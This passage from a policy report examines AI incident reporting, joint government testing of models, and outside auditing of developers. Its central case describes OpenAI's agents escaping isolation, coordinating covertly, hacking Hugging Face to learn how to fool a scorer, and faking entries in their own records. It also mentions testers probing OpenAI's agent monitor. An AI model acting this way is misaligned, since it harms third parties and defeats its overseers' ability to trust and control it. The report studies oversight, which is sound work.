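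Fines may also make companies more guarded, with lawyers approving every sentence. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters, but the Commission could not yet fine them at the time. In November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that companies were reporting incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. This could be a sign of guardedness, but her explanation was that companies sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. Outsiders can't judge whether companies are being guarded, because the reports and replies are confidential.

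The chapter offers companies less protection than Australia's limited-use rules. Under it, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission isn't required to ignore the report when it considers a fine. Companies will therefore learn from the first proceedings whether early disclosure counts in their favour.

The Commission has also treated some companies as partners. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative", and Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. This rewards openness and saves work on both sides, but companies on good terms with the regulator may also avoid formal questions. Outsiders can't check whether the Commission chose the recipients fairly, because it hasn't named them.

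On balance, the record supports legal backing, mainly because voluntary disclosure left the Commission without a full picture of the incidents, and formal questions at least obliged two companies to address the gaps. But the companies' latest replies came about four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission's powers are better suited to changing how companies prepare than to containing a break-in.

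### Volunteers and fines on one scale

Some of this work is voluntary and fits Himmelman's scale easily. The participants who drafted the code were coordinating, and the signatories' taskforce is also coordinating if its members change their practices to apply the code in the same way. A small company that accepts the chapter's offer of support from the AI Office is cooperating with the office.

The duties are harder to place on the scale, because it doesn't show whether an organization was forced to take part. If the Office ordered an evaluation, it would get the access to a model that Himmelman associates with cooperating, whether or not the company trusted the Office.

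The arrangement mainly builds the regulator's capacity. The AI Office receives full reports from competing developers, so it can learn things about each one's methods that the others don't know. To use this knowledge, it needs people who understand the reports. In 2025 the code's chairs presented Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no rules to enforce, as the model for recruiting them.

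## Government institutes testing together and building capacity

The European AI Office can demand a developer's test results, but it needs skilled staff to judge whether the tests were good. Most governments have the same need and fewer specialists. Ten institutes, including the AI Office, have tried to meet this need by testing models together and agreeing on methods.

### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

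In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul agreeing to form an international network of AI safety institutes. The Atlantic Council's 2024 commentary *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here’s what should happen next* described the statement as groundwork for sharing expertise, datasets and infrastructure, and possibly for training specialists. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

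In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The announcement by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says the new name reflects a closer focus on the science of testing. Britain became the network's coordinator. Two months later, NIST (2026) said the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

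The new name fits the members' work of comparing ways to measure AI systems. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside evaluators on choosing and running tests that software can grade. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model makes people better at a task such as building a weapon. Governments worry most about these subjects. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give agents particular attention next.

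### Three rounds of joint tests

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. According to MeriTalk, the pilot's topics included general academic knowledge and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model invents things that aren't in the text it was given.

The second round, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in English and nine other languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the results. Singapore ran all the tests, and other members checked answers in languages their staff spoke. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

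The third round, in July 2025, tested AI agents. All nine members other than the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking.

For the fraud and leak tests, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a hidden risk, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they couldn't hurt anyone.

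The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the second round, which tested conversation, the best results were around 99 per cent. The two rounds used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. A low pass rate also doesn't reflect only dangerous behaviour, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool wrongly. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed in these ways.

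Two other models graded the agents' work, as did speakers of each language. The better model grader disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The model graders were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

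The human graders also handled unclear cases differently. Some gave each one a pass or a fail, while others marked it as impossible to judge. They disagreed about whether an agent does harm by sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Translation also caused problems, because a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. Two institutes could therefore get different results from the same model because of differences in grading or translation.

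Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models. They started with the same settings and then changed one at a time, but most changes made little difference. One model reached its text limit in 81 per cent of its failures on the harder set of tasks, but doubling the limit hardly improved its score. Newer models may make better use of a higher limit.

The number of attempts mattered more. The institutes ran each task ten times, and on 57 per cent of the tasks in the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A single attempt at any of these tasks could have given the wrong impression. Five attempts made the overall score nearly as reliable as ten did. The fraud and leak results came from one attempt per task, so small differences between languages in those results mean little.

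### What to tell the other members

The British and American institutes have testing agreements with leading developers, which give them information that other institutes in their network lack. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that they decide what to pass on by asking whether the information includes a developer's secrets and whether a leak could help somebody misuse a model or build a more capable one. If both answers are no, the institutes would share the information by default. If either is yes, they would keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They would decide less certain cases individually.

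| Class | Contents | Reasons to share | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Members avoid repeating work and find it easier to agree | Few |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results for models already on sale | More institutes can run tests, and members get a common picture of what models can do | A method for drawing out a dangerous ability could help a criminal do the same, and developers may object to detailed results |
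| "High Trust" | Reports of cyberattacks on developers, test results and model access before release, model weights and trade secrets | Members get early warning and more reason to trust the two institutes | A leak could help thieves, competitors or hostile states, and developers might stop sharing |

A test result moves from the last class to the middle one on the day the developer releases the model. This protects the developer's plans, but the other members learn of a danger only once their own citizens can use the model.

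Developers have reason to worry about each added member. If each institute independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a particular file, the chance of a leak would be about 4 per cent with two institutes and about 18 per cent with ten. One of the ten, the EU AI Office, is also a regulator that can fine developers, so a company would have to consider that a file it shares with the American centre might reach that office.

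An institute that relies on developers' consent may lose access if they stop trusting it. Anthropic was very selective about who could access Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, so the other members could at least read them.

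Thurnherr also warns against sharing too much, even when sharing is safe. If every institute adopts the same method, they may all miss the same flaw. She recommends dividing her broad classes further, and Canada's institute has since suggested one such division for test methods. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to be open about a test's purpose and method but to withhold jailbreak details and datasets on weapons or hacking.

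### Four ways to build capacity

In the joint tests, the members shared staff, tasks and computing power, which counts as "cooperating" on Himmelman's scale. To reach "collaborating", they would also have to improve one another's ability to test models independently.

Shared software is the most durable help available. The British institute released its testing program, Inspect, for free in May 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, and Inspect sends them to a model, runs the tools the model calls, scores the results and keeps a record. Developers' systems format messages and tool calls differently, so Inspect converts them to a common form, which lets the same test run on many models. The institutes that ran the hacking tests used this common form and a version of one test set that the American centre had written. The network's guide points evaluators to Inspect and to Singapore's Moonshot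 because both come with many public tests installed. A recipient can keep using Inspect if Britain stops helping, but still needs computing power, access to models and people who understand the results.

Training is harder to trace. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to explore exchanging staff, but there is little public record of such exchanges. Kenya's learning by doing in the joint tests is better documented. In the second round, Kenyan staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, using Singapore's instructions. Five months later they wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and helped analyse the hacking results.

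The third method is to pool research money. The Frontier Model Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research. In July 2025 the British institute launched the £15 million Alignment Project to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its partners included Canada's institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and it offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and computing power. Grants like these train researchers and pay for new methods, but a team may break up when its grant ends. Pledges can also be unreliable. At its launch, the network announced about $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development. The American government closed the agency the following year.

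The fourth method is to help countries without a working institute, which may need help most. India announced an institute in January 2025 but was still advertising for a director in May 2026. Members of the network tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institution taking part. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, warns that India will have to follow standards that others write and that it can't test for itself.

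Outside the network, Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa, an AI governance organisation, opened a centre in October 2026 to train officials and auditors. They have also proposed a laboratory to test AI systems against African languages and conditions, allAfrica reports. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, wants African countries to rely less on foreign institutions to judge the AI systems they use. The centre is too new to have results.

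China has institutes of its own but isn't a member of the network. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers at a Beijing safety institute helped to write, assessed how ready 24 countries were to manage risks from frontier AI. Most had set up bodies responsible for this but were weaker at technical testing and at checking whether companies kept their commitments. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report recommends joint evaluations with comparable results, and making testing tools, standard methods and case studies available to more countries.

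These aims are close to the network's own, although the report isn't an official statement of the Chinese government. Its contributors included Alibaba, Tencent, a Cambridge researcher and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. Many of its proposals fall into Thurnherr's lowest-risk class. For example, Inspect is already public, so a Chinese or Ethiopian tester can use it without joining the network. Sharing results for unreleased models would be much harder, because American officials and developers fear that a leak would benefit rivals, including China.

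### How many auditors does a government need?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many staff a public body would need to audit advanced AI. It studies nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation and finance, and adjusts their staff numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry, which it puts at $25 billion. The table gives its figures for seven American regimes, starting with those where audits are most critical to public safety and a few companies dominate the market.

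| Regime | Public auditing staff | Adjusted to the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Telecommunications devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
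| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Public bodies do much of the auditing in nuclear security and aviation, whereas private firms do most of it for company accounts. Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditors if AI proves as risky as the nuclear and aviation industries and a few companies continue to dominate it. They assume examining a single threat could take up to a dozen people.

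The adjusted figures are very rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If they scaled staff in proportion to revenue, going from 40 nuclear specialists to at least 1,250 implies a nuclear industry worth $0.8 billion or less, and a small change in that estimate would change the result by hundreds of staff. The AI industry has also grown since 2024, but an auditor's workload depends more on how many models need testing than on how well they sell. The study didn't measure whether the existing regimes work. Its more dependable finding is that public bodies need far more staff when they do the testing themselves than when they supervise private auditors.

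By that standard, even the best-equipped institutes are small. The British institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, and the American centre is smaller. Stein and colleagues would reserve public testers for the most sensitive work, such as weapons-risk tests that require access to a model's internals. In their proposal, private auditors could check company procedures and run standard tests under public supervision.

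Smaller countries can't each hire hundreds of specialists, which is a good argument for the network. If testing for one threat takes a dozen people, an institute with 24 testers can cover two threats and rely on other members for the rest. This is safe only if the institute has good reason to trust their results, so the work on translation and grading is very important.

### Help that leaves an institute dependent

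An institute can become less independent even as it becomes more skilled. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, money and model access needed to run it. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and the part each member played in the network's joint tests.

African teams that designed their own tests but relied on others' resources were at most partly independent. Two teams that controlled both their tests and their resources were highly independent, and neither needed much money. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation, in a study of speech recognition. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, used university hardware and some rented computing power, with no outside funding. Adan and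 colleagues admit that the pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run a test again. Frontier models are also harder to test independently, because having hardware doesn't give an evaluator access to a closed model before its release.

Gifts from developers can make testers less independent. The African research community Masakhane used free credits from OpenAI when it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in African languages. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI interfered, but a tester who needs more credits next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that provides them. So does an institute that depends on developers for money, equipment or training. Anthropic's part in the Alignment Project, which funds outside research, is less troubling than paying for tests of Claude would be. Stein and colleagues suggest funding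 institutes from public budgets and industry fees. A legally required fee is safer than a donation because a company can't stop paying it after a bad result.

Institutes can also depend on developers in less obvious ways. One of the automatic judges in the third joint test was a large closed model, so the institutes relied on one developer's product to grade other models. The network's guide recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a sample of answers. The test results show that this check is essential for Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi.

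Members can also depend on each other. Singapore and Britain led the third round, ran models and built the analysis tools. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any round, even when testers used Kenya's own fraud tasks, and those tasks were scored with Singapore's methods. There is no record that Canada ran models either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation, and both countries may have chosen their roles.

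Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead the work, including scoring, on at least one type of harm, and to get direct access to models under written terms that last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep the tools and data they helped make. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly reported dedicated computing power. Giving it computing power and direct access to models would do more for its independence than inviting it again to write tasks for someone else's test.

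## Outside auditors: from the Hugging Face investigation to evaluators inside the company

Private evaluators, like many government institutes, depend on developers for access and computing power. In the summer of 2026, three outsiders relied on OpenAI for both while they worked in its offices to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for much longer than those three had.

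### How outsiders came to investigate

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many of them found a way to exchange messages on a message board and then a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

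Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

The two companies then worked together to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face could study what the agents had done on its servers, but only OpenAI had records of their reasoning. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check the technical account. On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave. The next day OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carry one out.

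### Six days with the records

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher started work at OpenAI that evening. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

Their agreement listed seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had occurred, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

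The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data, and OpenAI decided what to provide. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writer of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

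For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The full collection now covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The findings changed because the investigators learned for the first time that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own records. They would have missed this if they had stopped after two days or accepted the first set of transcripts as complete.

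Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR found no case of them lying but could not rule it out. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not question the other model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. That model, an internal research prototype, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

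### Who could edit the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is useful because it warns readers about important gaps without revealing confidential information, although they have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

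OpenAI sent four rounds of comments or cuts between 2 and 24 August. Some concerned emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR also discloses that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

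### Two accounts of one break-in

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. The lengths in the table come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | From 8 May to the response in late July, with plans for later | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
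| Main subject | What failed and what OpenAI will change | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Agents' own words | Almost none | Up to 30 quotations, plus paraphrases |

OpenAI drew on METR's findings, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The reports agree on the main facts: two models took part, the research prototype did most of the damage, and the agents were trying to succeed at their hacking test.

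OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI first said in July that the agents were after the test's solutions, and its August report again mentions solutions among the things they hoped to find. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that had accidentally been made impossible, so they were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

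The evidence for METR's view comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30 per cent. An AI agent made these classifications and the investigators didn't check them closely, so the figures support little more than a difference in emphasis. But the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions wouldn't stop an agent that wants to study the scorer.

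A more serious difference concerns the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents leaving each other messages in May. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline, then resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put these signs in its headline, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

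METR's report cannot help readers judge those decisions, because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. It also excluded the effects of training, although OpenAI reports that the research prototype had trained while agents could use an earlier message board. The outsiders learned a great deal about the agents but had no mandate to assess the company. In a blog review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's own report doesn't quote the reasoning of either the models or the employees.

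The inquiry counts as cooperating on Himmelman's scale, because OpenAI contributed data, staff time and computing power and METR contributed investigators. It was narrower than an audit, because METR did not check OpenAI's conduct against a standard.

### Desks inside the company

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising the same for OpenAI. Evaluators embedded in this way would not have to negotiate a new visit every time they had a question.

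Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

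Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators need. They need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to behave well. They also need financial and operational independence from the developer, access to information about how models were trained and how the safeguards work, and freedom to publish.

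METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and has begun talks with Hugging Face. METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed such reports before it got top-tier access, so the reviews alone are weak evidence that the access has made a difference.

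OpenAI moved in smaller steps. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors its internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject. ITPro describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
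- METR will assess the models' behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring, concentrating on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of NPR's reporting, gives some reasons. Assessors must involve OpenAI's management to have substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved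 list, and they cannot read internal chat. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, who has since left, objected that this treats assessors as contractors hired for particular tasks. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such work yet, and said it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Choice, pay, publication and escalation

The contracts differ most in what evaluators can publish and how freely they can talk to staff. Apollo described its terms in its own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

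| | Hugging Face inquiry | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 3 people | 6 people | 6 people |
| Time | 6 days | Continuing | 4 months |
| Talking to staff | Interviews on request | Open, apart from excluded subjects | Approved staff, and others if management takes part |
| What the developer can remove from reports | Any non-public information except the general terms | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
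| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether anything important is missing | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

The developer chose the evaluator in all three cases. The evaluators all have relevant expertise, but a developer unhappy with one could replace it with a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. There are also so few evaluators that METR now works inside two competing companies and has to keep each one's secrets from the other.

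METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for this work, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR does accept access and computing power, and during the Hugging Face inquiry it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It couldn't keep this as profit, but without it three people could not have analysed so much data in six days. As with the free credits that Masakhane used, such help could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass the company.

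Apollo's right to publish excludes information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored a warning, Apollo would need to find the warning in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes it harder to report problems that leave few records, such as pressure to meet a launch date.

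Press accounts of the two embedded arrangements don't describe any power for evaluators to halt a training run, or any right to take an urgent finding to the board or a regulator. Publishing a finding is a slow way to respond if an evaluator discovers in the middle of training that a model is dangerous. Giving evaluators the right to warn the board and a named authority in confidence would place little burden on the developer unless an evaluator found something that warranted a warning.

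Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only advise and publish. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people at a frontier developer would struggle just to read its internal documents, while large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about workload is convincing, because METR needed AI agents to read the records of a single incident.

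### How much assurance does an audit give?

A reader of an audit needs to know how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this.

| Level | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
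| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, and the auditor can also rule out any deception by the company that would affect the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

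The Hugging Face inquiry fits best at AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. The investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning and interviewed staff, which is deeper access than most outside evaluators get. They also checked whether OpenAI's data was complete by tracing random messages to their writers. But they relied on OpenAI's account of how the research prototype was meant to be used, and on its statement that nobody had edited the transcripts. The inquiry also covered only one incident, while AAL-2 calls for a broader view of the company.

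METR's work at Anthropic is more likely to reach AAL-2 because it covers risks, incidents and safety practices across the company. An investigator who must request each dataset, as METR did at OpenAI, falls far short of AAL-4 because the company could withhold a file that the investigator doesn't know exists.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a developer may retrain a model or alter its filters a week after the auditor leaves. They recommend combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major change or serious incident. An embedded team could do this more easily than visiting auditors because it would hear about changes when the staff did.

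### Closer access and weaker independence

An evaluator with deep access relies less on what the company claims, but needs the company's goodwill to get that access. At OpenAI, the investigators used extra transcripts to correct their own account, and they got those transcripts only because OpenAI invited them back.

Secrecy also leaves evaluators with few colleagues who can check their judgement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by codename. Developers would be unlikely to share such material without precautions like these.

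Lawsuits may also make developers more guarded with evaluators. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If an embedded evaluator published an engineer's candid remark, it could become evidence in such a case. Companies may want to control whom evaluators talk to partly for this reason, which also makes those conversations more valuable to outsiders.

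To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose alternatives to the usual arrangement in which the audited company pays its auditor. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, which would give evaluators a reason to be thorough even if the developer didn't welcome it. Government approval of its standards would give the non-profit authority.

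### Paying auditors who find nothing

Good audits are expensive, and a government may not be able to tell them from bad ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models what happens when a government tries to pay for good audits anyway. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy strategies that have worked well for others.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must have an auditor. Each auditor first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality auditor has some chance of catching unsafe development, but it loses 1 for each company it audits because it has to pay for tools and staff. A low-quality auditor catches nothing and breaks even. The companies see their auditor's quality and then compete in pairs to bring a new capability to market. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is high-quality.

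In the model, an unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. If an auditor catches it, it must slow to a safe company's pace or below. Suppose s is 2, the prize is large and no auditor can catch anyone. The companies would be better off as a group if all were safe whenever the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, or 50 per cent. But without outside pressure they settle on safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 83 per cent. Between those figures, good auditors can make everyone better off by deterring unsafe work. The figures are high because the model counts only the companies' own gains and losses. Counting harm to the public would make safety worthwhile at much lower risks.

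Suppose the government has 4 to spend on each audit, and companies behave safely only when their auditor is good. The table shows what each kind of auditor earns, after costs, under three payment rules.

| Payment rule | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every auditor | 3 | 4 |
| Pay only for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| Pay unless the auditor missed unsafe behaviour | 3 | 0 |

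Paying every auditor rewards bad auditors for saving money on their work. Paying auditors only when they catch an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call "Adversarial Incentives", may attract good auditors at first, while there are many unsafe companies to catch. But once companies learn to behave in front of good auditors, those auditors have nothing to catch and lose money. They then stop investing in quality, and companies can go back to cutting corners with little risk of being caught.

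Their remedy, "Vigilant Incentives", is the third rule in the table. The government pays the auditor unless it finds evidence of unsafe behaviour that the auditor should have detected. A good auditor then earns money for deterring problems, even if it never reports one.

The government still has to find the failures that bad auditors miss, and in the table it finds all of them. If it finds only a fraction, q, a bad auditor earns 4(1 − q) on average, so a good auditor earns more only when q is above one quarter. Bova and colleagues therefore stress that governments must be well able to monitor the market themselves. This may be difficult for frontier AI, since in 2026 even the developers overlooked break-ins by their own agents for months.

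The rule can also slow companies down when the risks are low, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. They find that private auditors balance safety against this slowdown better than a government that regulates the companies directly. But paying auditors helps less when the market has 10 companies instead of 50, and frontier AI has fewer than 10. Companies in the model also can't choose a lenient auditor, though real developers might.

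### State laws and the demand for audits

No government funds the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company could decline to renew it. State legislation could create steadier demand for audits. Examples include Illinois's SB 315 and two bills that California's legislature has considered, SB 813 and AB 1405.

The 2025 text of SB 813 would let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could then use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries caused by the model. This would give developers a reason to get audited without requiring it. But a certificate from a lenient body would protect a developer as well as one from a strict body, so the bodies might compete for business by lowering their standards. The attorney general could counter this in the way Bova and colleagues recommend, by withdrawing approval from a body that had certified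 a model despite faults it should have found.

AB 1405, also in its 2025 text, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. An engineer who knew that an auditor had ignored a serious fault would then have somewhere to report it, and the state would have a better chance of learning which audits had failed.

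## What competition law allows rivals to do together

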